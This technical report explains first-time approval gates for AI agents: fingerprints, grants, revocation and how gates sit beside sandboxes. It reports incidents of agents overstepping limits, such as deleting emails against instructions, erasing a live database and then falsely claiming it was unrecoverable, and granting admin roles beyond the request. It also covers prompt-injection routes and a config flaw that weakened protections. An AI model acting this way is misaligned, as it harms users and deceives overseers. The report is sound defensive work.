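# First-time approval gates for AI agents: when an agent must ask its user before acting

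## Background: grants, fingerprints and security boundaries

A first-time approval gate is software that makes an AI agent ask its user before taking a kind of action it has not taken before. When the same kind of action comes up again, the gate lets the agent proceed without asking. Developers use these gates for agents that send email, run commands or spend money, because an unwanted action can be harmful but asking before every step would make the agent too tedious to be worth using.

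Suppose an agent handles someone's email. On Monday the user tells it to send the minutes of a meeting to Dana, a new colleague. When the agent tries to send the message, the user sees a prompt to allow email to Dana's address and approves it. On Tuesday the agent writes to Dana again, with a new subject and text, and the message goes out without a prompt. On Wednesday the agent tries to write to Lee, whom the user has never approved, and the user sees another prompt.

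In this report, an *agent* is a language model connected to tools through which it acts, such as email, files, a command line or payments. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, uses the word similarly, for systems that combine a language model with other components to run external tools. The model itself only produces text. To send an email, it writes a *tool call*, a single request to use a tool, made up of the tool's name (send an email) and its arguments (the recipient, subject and message). Ordinary software then carries out the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools in this way.

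A *first-time-action gate* checks an agent's tool call before it runs. The gate computes a value from the call, called the *fingerprint*, and looks for a matching *grant*, which is a recorded permission for an action with a stated scope and lifetime. If a grant matches, the gate lets the action through; otherwise, it asks the user. In the email example, the fingerprint depends only on the tool's name and the recipient's address. The gate finds no match for Monday's email, so it asks the user, whose approval creates a grant for email to that address. The grant might last until the user withdraws it. Tuesday's email has a different message but the same fingerprint, so the gate lets it through without asking.

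Products and research systems give grants different lifetimes. In OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs its coding agent, Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Two of the research systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, IsolateGPT and GAAP, treat a user's answer as a change to the rules and apply it to later requests. Michael and Roesner are wary of systems that learn from such answers without letting users undo the result, because a decision may not suit every later occasion. Only six of the 21 systems they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards.

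The choice of fingerprint determines which later actions an approval covers. If the fingerprint contained only the tool's name, the user's approval of an email to Dana would also cover emails to Lee and every other address. This error is a *false match*, where a new action looks already granted, so the gate doesn't ask the user. If the fingerprint included the text of the message, Tuesday's email and every email after it would look new. This is *false novelty*, where a granted action looks new and the user has to approve it again unnecessarily.

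### Authorisation and containment

The email gate is a form of authorisation, which determines whether the agent may attempt an action. Containment is separate, and limits what the agent's software can reach, whatever it attempts. The best-known containment control is a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system or a container limits the files and networks that a process can reach.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex manual, distinguishes the sandbox mode from the approval policy. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask before it acts. In the usual setting for a project under version control, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project's folder without asking, but it asks before editing a file elsewhere or running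 a command that needs the network. Codex can also send these requests to an optional *automated reviewer*, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user.

Containment continues to limit an action after the user has authorised it. OpenAI explains in its notes on sandboxing that any program a Codex command starts, such as a test runner, inherits the limits of the sandbox. A user who allows a script to run has agreed to the script as the prompt described it, but once it is running, only the sandbox limits what it touches.

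A sandbox around the user's laptop does little to contain the email agent, because its messages leave through a mail provider's servers. Narrow credentials can contain it instead. The user might connect the agent to an account that can send mail only to addresses inside the company, so that the agent can't email an outsider even if it gets confused. But the agent could still write to any of the user's five thousand colleagues, when the user may want it to write only to Dana. Authorisation can add this finer control, because a gate can require the user's approval before the agent first writes to each colleague.

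### Security boundaries and defence in depth

An agent's *primary security boundary* is the control designed to hold even if the agent misbehaves, such as a sandbox or narrowly limited credentials. *Defence in depth* means using several protective layers, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. When a control fails, it matters a good deal whether it was the primary boundary or an additional layer.

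Microsoft had to draw that line for Windows to decide which reported flaws deserve a security update. Its servicing criteria, which date from 2018 and were last revised in October 2024, define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The classic example is the separation between the core of the operating system and ordinary programs. Another is AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for applications. A process inside it must not be able to read or tamper with anything outside, except as its stated capabilities allow. If a flaw defeats a boundary's security goal and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance.

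Microsoft sets a lower standard for defence-in-depth features, which give some protection against a threat but may, by design, be unable to stop it completely. By default Microsoft does not issue a security update when someone finds a way around one, though it may fix the problem in a later version of Windows. Microsoft reasons that such a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a real boundary or another technique, such as tricking a person. Under the criteria, a component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one.

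User Account Control is the feature on Microsoft's lists most similar to an agent's approval gate. It requires an administrator's consent before a program makes system-wide changes to Windows, and Microsoft classes it as a defence-in-depth feature.

It would be wrong to conclude that a prompt can never be part of a boundary. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a planned feature of Windows 11 that also asks the user to approve each administrative task, and Microsoft does call this one a security boundary. The difference lies in what happens after the user agrees. Windows uses a hidden, separate user account to create the administrator's privileges for that one process, and it destroys them when the process ends. Malicious software running under the user's everyday account cannot get at the privileged session, because the session belongs to a different account. Microsoft warns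 readers not to confuse the new feature with User Account Control for this reason. The user sees a request for approval either way, and the isolated account behind it is what earns the stronger label. (The design has yet to prove itself in general use: Microsoft listed it in an October 2025 update, then reverted it and promised a later release.)

By these standards, a first-time-action gate alone is not a security boundary, just as User Account Control is not. It relies on a fingerprint that may be wrong and a user who may not be paying attention, and either can fail without a break-in. Microsoft's reassurance about bypasses applies only where a security boundary behind the gate protects against the same harm. If the email agent has full use of the mailbox and can write to anyone, there is no such boundary, and the email is sent when the gate fails.

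### Earlier gates of the same kind

Asking once and remembering the answer predates AI agents. Secure Shell (SSH) is a standard for logging in to remote computers, and the user's machine needs a way to check that it has reached the right server. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, describe a simple strategy. The user's machine accepts the server's key without checking it on the first connection, saves it, and compares it with the key presented on every later connection. If the keys don't match, the software should warn the user. Ylonen and Lonvick acknowledge that an impostor present at the first connection would get through, but argue that security tools improve nothing if people find them too awkward to use. Miller (2026), in *Host key update mechanism for SSH*, identifies this practice as the origin of the phrase "trust on first use", and notes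 that when a server changes its key for a legitimate reason, the user's machine cannot distinguish the change from an attack. In SSH, the word "fingerprint" means a short value computed from a key, which two people can compare over the telephone.

Phones brought the same practice to the general public. Since Android 6.0, users have granted permissions while an app is running instead of at installation, according to Android Developers, Google's guidance for app makers. On Apple's devices, the user receives a request with an explanation the first time an app tries to use the camera, the microphone or another app's data, and can change the answer later, according to Apple's *App privacy access settings*. Location works the same way. Every Android app also runs in a sandbox and requests permission when it needs something outside it, according to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*.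 Since Android 11, the prompts for location, microphone and camera have included the option "Only this time", and the system revokes sensitive permissions from newer apps that go unused for a few months.

First-time approval is harder to implement for an agent than for SSH or a phone. SSH compares one key with another, and a phone's prompts cover a fairly short list of permissions that the operating system's maker drew up in advance. There is no such list for an agent's tool calls. Two shell commands may differ by a single character and do entirely different things, or look quite different and do the same thing. Someone therefore has to write a rule, called the fingerprint, that sorts tool calls into kinds.

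### Where unwanted actions come from

Some unwanted actions begin with the agent itself. In a March 2026 threat model, Anthropic describes an overeager agent that understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It might use a credential it happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic considers this hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic lists honest mistakes separately.

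In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent compresses the earlier part of a session to make room for more, and that this removed her instruction to wait.

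Yue had asked for an approval step, but that request was only a sentence in the model's context. A first-time-action gate keeps the rule in separate software that checks each tool call, so the check still runs if compaction removes the instruction from the context.

Other people can also cause unwanted actions through *prompt injection*, which is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as instructions. An email agent is badly exposed because it reads messages from strangers, and one of those messages may contain text meant to make the agent forward private documents. Michael and Roesner attribute the problem to agents mixing up instructions and data, which they regard as unavoidable. Fifteen of the systems they surveyed come with a description of what they defend against, and in most of these descriptions the agent is not malicious but can make things up or follow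 injected instructions.

An agent that blunders is not trying to avoid the prompt, so the gate will catch many of its mistakes because they are unusual. An attacker who injects a message, however, may know how the gate works and can aim for actions that the user has probably already granted. The email gate will prompt the user if the documents are to be forwarded to an unfamiliar address, but not if they are to go to Dana, whose account the attacker may have taken over.

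Whether such a gate helps the agent's user therefore depends on three questions: when the agent should ask, what should count as the same action, and how much the gate adds where a security boundary already exists.

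## How a first-time-action gate works, step by step

A first-time-action gate follows the same short procedure for every tool call:

```
when the agent proposes a tool call:
    f = fingerprint(call)
    if the fingerprint fails:
        log the failure and refuse
    if a standing denial covers the call:
        log the denial and refuse
    if no live grant matches f:
        answer = ask the user, showing the whole call
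        if no answer arrives in time:
            log the timeout and refuse
        record the answer, with its scope and expiry
        if the answer is "deny":
            log the denial and refuse
    execute the call exactly as checked
    log the call, the grant and the result
```

A grant is live if it has not expired and the user has not revoked it. A standing denial is a stored instruction never to allow a certain kind of action.

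The gate checks denials before grants so that an old permission cannot override a ban. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses this order. In Anthropic's example, a user blocks every command of Amazon's cloud tool, so a narrower rule allowing the one command that lists stored files has no effect. Denials apply even in the mode that skips Claude Code's prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a permission program for MCP tools that similarly applies the most restrictive rule when several match a call.

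The software must then run the same call that it checked. According to *Tool Approval*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's model-evaluation program Inspect normally converts a call's arguments to their final form before anyone approves them. The tool then runs on values rebuilt from the approved version, and the call fails if the rebuilt values differ from the originals.

The log needs to show what happened as well as what the user decided. When Inspect supervises outside agents that run their own tools, UK AISI warns that a logged approval means only that Inspect permitted the call. The agent may never have run it. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for programmers, recommends a "receipt" for each action, which the programmer can compare with the state of the mailbox or database.

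### A six-action example

Suppose an agent handles office correspondence, and its gate uses the tool and recipient as each action's fingerprint. The user approves every prompt, and the gate stores each approval.

| Action | Fingerprint | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Email Ana | send email + Ana | Asks |
| 2. Email Ana again | send email + Ana | Stays silent |
| 3. Email Ben with the budget attached | send email + Ben | Asks |
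| 4. Delete a draft | delete draft + no recipient | Asks |
| 5. Email Ana with the budget attached | send email + Ana | Stays silent |
| 6. Email an outside list with the payroll attached | send email + outside list | Asks |

The gate avoids a needless prompt at action 2, but the lack of a prompt at action 5 is harder to justify. The user has agreed to email Ana and to send Ben the budget, but has never agreed to send Ana the budget. The gate doesn't detect the difference because this fingerprint doesn't include attachments, although a different one could.

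At action 6 the gate prompts the user because the list is a new recipient. It would have let the agent send the same payroll file to Ana without asking. The prompt should therefore show the whole call, including the attachment, so that the user has a chance to notice what the fingerprint leaves out.

The approval at action 4 also covers every later deletion of a draft, which the user may not expect. A deletion has no recipient, so these deletions all have the same fingerprint, and the gate allows them without further approval.

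### When the gate cannot get an answer

If nobody is available to approve an action, perhaps because the agent is working overnight, the safe response is to refuse it. The same applies if the gate cannot compute a fingerprint, for instance because a shell command is too convoluted for its software to interpret. In both cases, the gate has no evidence that the user agreed to the action. The user can retry a refused email in the morning but cannot recall one the agent has sent. Refusal also prevents attackers from bypassing the gate by injecting an instruction that makes the agent write a call the gate cannot interpret. Michael and Roesner list this kind of refusal, known as failing closed, among the established principles of permission systems.

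Several products deny a call by default when it lacks a required approval. OpenClaw blocks a request to run a command if the prompt times out or no approval screen is reachable, according to its documentation, *Exec approvals*. Claude Code has a mode that never prompts and instead denies calls that would need an answer, according to Anthropic. Mixtape, a toolkit for building agents in Rust, denies every call without a grant unless the developer turns prompting on, a default meant for scripts and unattended agents. Inspect rejects a call if none of its approval rules covers it. According to UK AISI, it also rejects a call if the code that should display it to the approver crashes, so an approver never sees a makeshift version.

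If the user is present when the fingerprint fails, the gate can ask for one-time approval instead of refusing, as long as it doesn't store a grant. Claude Code asks when it cannot fully interpret a command that might otherwise count as harmless, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Yan's program uses a model to classify tools by their consequences, and it asks the user about a call if the classification fails or the model's confidence is low.

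These precautions help only when the gate is on. When OpenClaw runs on a real machine rather than in a sandbox, it allows any command by default, without ordinary approval prompts. A user who wants approvals has to choose a stricter setting.

### The choices at a prompt

Mixtape's *approval.rs*, the published code for the toolkit's command-line prompt, offers four answers. "Yes" runs the call without creating a grant. "Exact match" creates a grant for the same tool with exactly the same arguments. The program recognises those arguments by their *hash*, a short value computed from them. "Trust tool" creates a grant for every call to that tool. "No" refuses the call.

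Neither of the remembered choices suits email very well. As in the earlier example with Dana, an exact match would cover too little, and trusting the whole tool would cover too much. The tool-plus-recipient grant falls between the two.

Claude Code's prompts offer a middle choice for shell commands. When the agent wants to run a project's tests, the user can approve the test command with any options added after it. Anthropic says Claude Code offers lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the action once or write a rule by hand. If the user gives lasting approval to several commands joined together, Claude Code stores a separate rule for each one that needed approval, up to five, so the rules still apply when those commands are combined differently.

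OpenClaw's "Always allow here" is narrower. It covers only the same command, with the same arguments, in the folder where the user approved it. Grants from before version 2026.8.1 were not tied to a folder. OpenClaw deactivated them with the upgrade instead of guessing which folder the user had meant, so users have to approve those commands again.

Users may want the gate to remember a refusal too. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to the programs people use them from, defines four kinds of answer in *agent-client-protocol 0.1.1*: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. Products need not offer all four. In *ACP*, a feature request on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user pointed out that Cursor's command-line version lacked "reject always", and that refusing the same unwanted tool by hand became tedious in long sessions.

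### How long a grant lasts

A grant may last for one use, one session, the life of a project, or until the user withdraws it. In code, the difference can be as small as one flag. The published code for Zagens, a command-line program for running agents, stores each approval under the call's fingerprint, with a flag for whether the approval lasts for the session. When the same fingerprint comes up again, the program checks the flag and either allows the call or asks again.

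| Lifetime | Published example | When the user sees another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One use | "Yes" in mixtape; an approval in Zagens without the session flag | The next time the action comes up |
| Session | "Exact match" and "trust tool" in mixtape; file edits in Claude Code | In the next session |
| Project | Shell commands in Claude Code | In a different project |
| Permanent | Approvals for scheduled jobs in OpenClaw, by default | After the user revokes the grant |

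Claude Code keeps its project grants in a settings file, usually in the project's top-level folder, and applies them to later sessions anywhere in the project. But it drops approvals of file edits when the session ends, according to Anthropic. Mixtape lets developers store grants either in memory, where they last until the program exits, or in a file, where they persist.

A long-lived grant reduces the number of prompts, but the user's reasons for giving it may stop applying. If Ana leaves the company, the agent can still email her. An expiry date limits this problem by making the user reconsider from time to time. In OpenClaw, a user can set one when approving a scheduled job, or an administrator can set a default number of days for all future grants of this kind. Existing grants keep the terms the user agreed to, even if the default changes. After a grant expires, the agent's next attempt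 brings up an ordinary prompt.

OpenClaw also permanently cancels a scheduled job's grant if someone edits the job in any substantial way, even if they later restore the original version. Pausing the job and restarting it unchanged doesn't affect the grant. The grant covers one command in one folder with one set of environment settings, and a difference of a single byte brings the prompt back.

### Expiry and reuse of a one-time approval

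A one-time approval has its own risks, because time passes between the user's answer and the action. The agent might change the call in the meantime, or the software might run it twice after a network error.

The design in UT Austin's lecture addresses these problems with a short record. When the user approves an action, the software stores a hash of the exact action, the user's identity, the time, an expiry time 15 minutes later, and a *nonce* (a random value valid for a single use). Just before executing the action, the software checks that the approval has not expired, that the action still produces the same hash, and that the nonce has not been used. It then marks the nonce as used. The approval therefore cannot be reused or applied to a different action.

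Suppose the user approves action 6 once, after checking that the payroll file contains only totals. If the hash covers the attachment's contents as well as its name, the agent cannot swap in a version with everyone's salaries. The lecture's example, a program that publishes a quiz, includes a hash of the questions for this reason. The program also rechecks facts that the user relied on, such as that no student has yet attempted the quiz. If any of these facts has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

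OpenClaw applies similar checks to commands. It rejects a second use of a one-time approval and refuses to run a script that has changed since the approval. OpenClaw describes this file check as best-effort, because a program can load further code in ways the check does not follow. If it cannot identify exactly one file to check, it refuses to run the command even with an approval.

The gate also needs a rule for cancelled tasks, because a user may stop the agent while a prompt is still open on another device and then tap "allow" by mistake. The Agent Client Protocol requires agents to treat any pending request from a cancelled task as not approved, and advises them to ignore late answers.

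### Revocation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines "revoke" as taking away previously authorised access. In a first-time-action gate, revoking means removing a grant, so that the next matching call triggers a prompt.

How soon the removal of a grant takes effect depends on when the software reads its list of grants. Claude Code users can remove a rule while the agent is working, and the change applies from the agent's next tool call. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.234 did not process the user's request until the agent finished its turn, which could be too late to stop an unwanted action.

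In OpenClaw, when a revocation takes effect depends on the kind of grant. OpenClaw checks a scheduled job's grant at every use, so revoking it blocks the next run, though a command that has just passed the check may still start. Users can also give Codex lasting permission to use a particular MCP tool. OpenClaw reads these grants only when it prepares a session, so a session already under way keeps the old permission. According to OpenClaw, the user has to start a new session or restart the program for the change to take effect, and may also have to delete a separate approval that Codex has stored.

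Some systems provide no clear way to revoke a permission. Of the 30 papers and projects Michael and Roesner considered for their survey, 21 describe a concrete way to control an agent's tool calls according to each user's wishes. Six of those clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, but two of the six allow it only between sessions. In IsolateGPT, one of these two, a user who regrets an answer has to wait until the session ends to change it.

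Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and the chat and agent modes of ChatGPT. Where an agent had permissions to grant, they granted one, revoked it, and repeated the task to see whether the agent still had access. Most of these products did better than the research systems at letting users change their minds.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on the user's computer, was an exception. Once a user gave Cowork access to a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw it within the app. Cowork's prompt suggested that starting a new task would end the permission. A new session did start without it, but the old session stayed in the app's history and regained access if the user reopened it. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only ways to withdraw access permanently were to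 use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

Users could easily miss this problem, because someone who checked a new session would see that Cowork had no access to the folder and might reasonably conclude that the permission was gone. A list of live grants, each with a button to revoke it, would avoid the confusion. OpenClaw provides one for scheduled jobs, and its list also shows the exact command and how many times the agent has used each grant.

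### Why the gate must be code outside the model

An agent may act without asking even when it has been told to ask first. Summer Yue gave her OpenClaw agent that instruction, and it deleted her emails anyway. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she blamed her own "rookie mistake", but her trial on a small inbox could not have revealed the problem. Yan concludes from the case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late.

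A similar failure in July 2025 involved an agent on the coding platform Replit. According to UT Austin's lecture, the user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but the agent had credentials for the live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then falsely told the user that the data could not be restored. Software that blocked changes to the live database would have enforced the user's instruction regardless of how the model interpreted it. A log kept outside the model would have provided a record that didn't depend on the agent's account.

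An approval setting in a product's menu can have the same weakness if a model decides when it applies. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each of its email tools: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Michael and Roesner asked Claude to write an email, and it created a draft without asking them. The browser's log showed the request was labelled as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from what they had asked it to do. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026.

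An unsent draft does little damage, and the user had asked for an email. Michael and Roesner also could not see how the product worked internally, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. They still conclude that a model was sometimes reviewing actions in the user's place without telling the user. Users could not turn this off, because one of the two other settings removed the prompt and the other blocked the tool.

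Claude Code separates the two roles more clearly. Anthropic explains that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. The user's instructions influence what the model tries to do but cannot change what the program allows.

Once the check is in code, every action still has to pass through that code. Inspect cannot intercept some MCP tool calls, because they run on the model provider's servers while the model is still writing its answer. According to UK AISI, Inspect stops with an error if approval is on, instead of letting these calls go unchecked. ChatGPT was less consistent when Michael and Roesner tested it. In chat mode, it asked for approval before every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, it opened Gmail without asking, and they found no permission settings for the browser.

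The agent must also be unable to create its own grants or answer its own prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps its saved grants in a protected folder and, in its ordinary modes, does not automatically approve the agent's changes to that folder. An agent that can operate the mouse and keyboard could also click "allow" itself. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval window from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting. These measures do not cover browser automation or other companies' automation software on the same machine. OpenClaw advises users who use approval prompts not to give a model they do not trust unrestricted control of the computer.

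## How the gate fits beside the primary security boundary

A sandbox still limits a shell command after a first-time-action gate has let it through. According to Anthropic's sandbox manual, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code judges a command from its text, sometimes with an automated reviewer's help, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process.

### What the boundary stops whatever the user clicks

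Suppose a user approves a script that installs software for a project, and the script also tries to change a settings file in the user's home folder. In Claude Code's sandbox, the change fails because by default commands can write only to the working folder and its subfolders. The user's approval also does not cover any attempt by the script to contact an unfamiliar server.

These limits depend on the sandbox's settings. Unless the user blocks access, the sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys for cloud services. It covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so Claude Code's own file tools and any MCP tools run outside it, subject only to permission rules. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything.

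A sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out the user's SSH keys, and that an agent with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and reach the network.

Narrow credentials similarly limit what an agent can do with services on other computers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an arrangement for git, which developers use to track and share versions of their code. The copy of git inside the sandbox has only a limited credential, which it presents to a go-between program called a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is sending its work only to the configured branch (a separate line of versions), then attaches the real access token and passes the request to GitHub. Even if the user mistakenly approved sending work to another branch, the proxy would block it.

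### What remains inside the boundary

An agent can do a lot of harm with access it is supposed to have. It can email the wrong colleague from an account it is allowed to use, or delete a file from a project folder that the sandbox deliberately leaves open. Claude Code's "auto-allow" setting runs sandboxed commands without prompts, and these commands can modify project files even when the file-editing tools would need approval. A few deletions still trigger a prompt, such as an attempt to delete the user's whole home folder.

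Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. When a user asked a fourth agent to cancel "my job", it chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else.

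In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automated reviewer blocked the action. A credential that could grant only billing roles would also have blocked it, but someone would have had to think of that restriction beforehand.

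The gate handles cases that the sandbox can't, because the sandbox has no information about which colleague the user meant or whose job the agent should cancel. The user usually knows, and the gate lets them clarify before the agent acts.

### A gate inside the sandbox

Under Claude Code's "regular permissions" setting, a shell command goes through the usual permission check and then runs in the sandbox. The user answers more prompts than under auto-allow but has some control over what happens inside the project. If the user approves a bad command, the damage is limited to the files and servers the sandbox leaves open.

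The two settings enforce the same limits on file and network access. They differ only in whether a sandboxed command needs permission to start, so a developer can turn off the prompts without weakening those limits.

### A gate at the sandbox's edge

NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes how the company's NemoClaw, a package for running agents such as OpenClaw in a sandbox, puts an approval gate on outgoing network traffic. The agent can reach only destinations on a list. When it tries another host, OpenShell, the software that manages the sandbox, blocks the connection and logs the attempt. The operator sees the host, the port and the program that made the request, and approves or denies it. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the destination to the list.

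According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, the approval lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, which restores the original list. A rejected destination stays blocked unless the operator later allows it. The operator can also approve all waiting requests at once with a single confirmation.

A gate in this position responds to what a program does, even if that differs from what the agent described in its tool call. If an approved script unexpectedly contacts a new server, the operator still gets a prompt. The connection is already blocked when the prompt appears, so the gate needs no special rule for an operator who is away.

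But the destination is a coarse basis for a decision. Once an email agent is allowed to reach the mail provider, messages to Lee and Dana go to the same host, so a check on the host can't tell them apart. Claude Code also asks about new network domains, and its built-in proxy decides by hostname without inspecting encrypted traffic. Anthropic says that in auto mode, the automated reviewer considers new hosts so the user doesn't have to.

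Approving an action at the sandbox's edge also has a larger effect than approving one inside it, because it enlarges the sandbox. If commands can read the user's keys and the user approves a new host, a later command may be able to send the keys to that host. Claude Code has an even broader exception for commands that fail because of the sandbox. If the user approves, Claude may retry such a command outside the sandbox, where it runs without containment. Administrators can turn this option off.

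For users who would rather not see network prompts, NVIDIA offers a "Personal" tier, which opens the two ports that web traffic normally uses to almost any address. NVIDIA warns that an agent on this tier can send the user's data, without a prompt, to any service it can reach on those ports, and recommends the tier only for trusted work with trusted data. The controls on files and other ports still apply.

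### A gate with no sandbox behind it

OpenClaw can run commands on the user's real machine, and its command approvals can serve as a first-time-action gate. According to OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, the "ask" setting runs commands that match a stored list and asks a person about all others. The "auto" setting sends eligible new commands to an automated reviewer first. The "full" setting, the default on a real machine, skips ordinary prompts.

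OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* lists the sandbox as also off by default, so a new installation normally has neither layer around its commands. A user who changes only the approval setting to "ask" gets a gate with no sandbox behind it. With the sandbox turned on, commands run in a container that, in its standard form, has no network connection and a mostly read-only file system. OpenClaw says this is not a perfect boundary but limits the damage when the model does something foolish.

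According to OpenClaw, its approvals reduce the risk of running a command by accident, but they are not a per-user authorisation boundary and do not make files read-only. If two colleagues share an agent and one of them permanently approves a command, the approval is stored for the agent, so it also applies to the other colleague's requests. An approved command can change any file that the machine's own permissions allow it to change.

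OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats each installation as serving one person or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority. OpenClaw describes approvals as guardrails for what the operator intends, and recommends sandboxing and separate machines where users need a strong boundary. People who don't trust each other should run separate installations, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate computers.

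Like Microsoft, OpenClaw uses its definition of a boundary to sort vulnerability reports. If injected text only causes an agent to use powers it already has, OpenClaw closes the report without action. The report needs to show that the attack got past a policy, a login check or a sandbox.

OpenClaw calls the lack of prompts a deliberate choice for a trusted operator, but it takes other precautions. On most chat services, for instance, it sends a pairing code to a stranger who messages the agent and does not process the message. These precautions control who can give the agent instructions, but they do little when the agent misunderstands its owner or finds injected instructions on a web page its owner asked it to read.

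OpenClaw has expressed some doubt about its default of running without prompts. Its blog post *Safer Than YOLO* says this suits trusted automation and sandboxed machines but is "too blunt" as the only good answer for everyday use. OpenClaw introduced the "auto" setting as an alternative and said it might eventually become the default for more users. OpenClaw kept the existing default, on the principle that the project should protect people without taking away the operator's choice.

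### How much the gate adds

A simple calculation gives a sense of the gate's contribution. Consider only the harmful actions that the boundary permits. Let *q* be the share of them that arrive with an ungranted fingerprint, so that the gate asks the user. Let *c* be the chance that the user refuses one of these actions when asked. The gate stops an action only if it asks and the user refuses, so:

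```
share of harmful actions stopped = q × c
```

The value of *c* used here, 0.136, comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. The values of *q* are illustrative.

| Per 1,000 harmful actions inside the boundary | q = 1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The gate asks the user about | 1,000 | 300 |
| The user refuses | 136 | about 41 |
| Go ahead | 864 | about 959 |

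If every harmful action looks new, the gate stops 13.6% of them. If only three in ten look new, it stops about 4%.

Each factor limits how much improving the other can help. If a much clearer prompt raised *c* to 0.5 while *q* stayed at 0.3, the gate would stop 15% of the harmful actions. Even a user who never made a mistake could stop only 30%, because the other 70% would match existing grants and produce no prompt. A more detailed fingerprint would raise *q* but also produce more prompts about harmless actions, and the user might read each one less carefully.

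These percentages are rough guides for any particular gate. The testers saw a plainly dangerous shell command, and people may be better at spotting an email addressed to the wrong person, or worse at judging a cloud role with an obscure name. The formula also counts all harmful actions equally, though one refusal that saves a company's database could justify many prompts.

The same method shows why the boundary comes first. Let *b* be the share of attempted harmful actions that the boundary stops. If the two layers work independently, the share that gets past both is (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q* × *c*). Suppose the boundary stops 90 of every 100 attempts (also an illustrative figure) and every remaining action looks new. Ten attempts get past the boundary, and the gate reduces that number to between eight and nine. With the same gate and no boundary, about 86 of the 100 would succeed.

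### When both layers fail together

That calculation assumes that a fault in one layer does not affect the other. Engineers call a fault that defeats several layers at once a *common-cause failure*, and a gate and a sandbox can share one in several ways.

The gate and the sandbox may depend on the same parser, the part of a program that works out the structure of a command. Claude Code lets users list commands that should run outside the sandbox, for tools that do not work inside it. A product with a similar list might use one parser both to recognise the listed commands and to compute the gate's fingerprints. If that parser mistakes a new command for a listed one that the user has already approved, the gate finds a matching grant and the command runs outside the sandbox. The operating system's own checks do not have this weakness, because they apply to the file a process tries to open rather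 than to the command's text.

One configuration file may control both the approval gate and the sandbox. Claude Code combines its permission rules with its sandbox settings, so a rule that lets the agent edit a folder outside the project also lets sandboxed shell commands write there. A user who adds the rule to avoid prompts about editing may not realise that it widens the sandbox too. Organisations can enforce some of these settings centrally, but Anthropic notes that a developer can always add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

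A layer can also be missing without the user noticing. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is not installed, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A user who relaxed the permission rules because they were relying on the sandbox may then have little protection from either. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

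The most direct common cause is an agent that can edit the settings or the stored grants. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a serious flaw of this kind. OpenClaw gave its agents a tool for changing the program's configuration and kept a list of settings the tool must not touch, but it did not keep the list up to date as it added settings. Injected text could have led an agent to change how OpenClaw ran commands, handled network traffic and applied the operator's policies, and the changes would have survived a restart. OpenClaw has since limited the tool to a short list of permitted settings.

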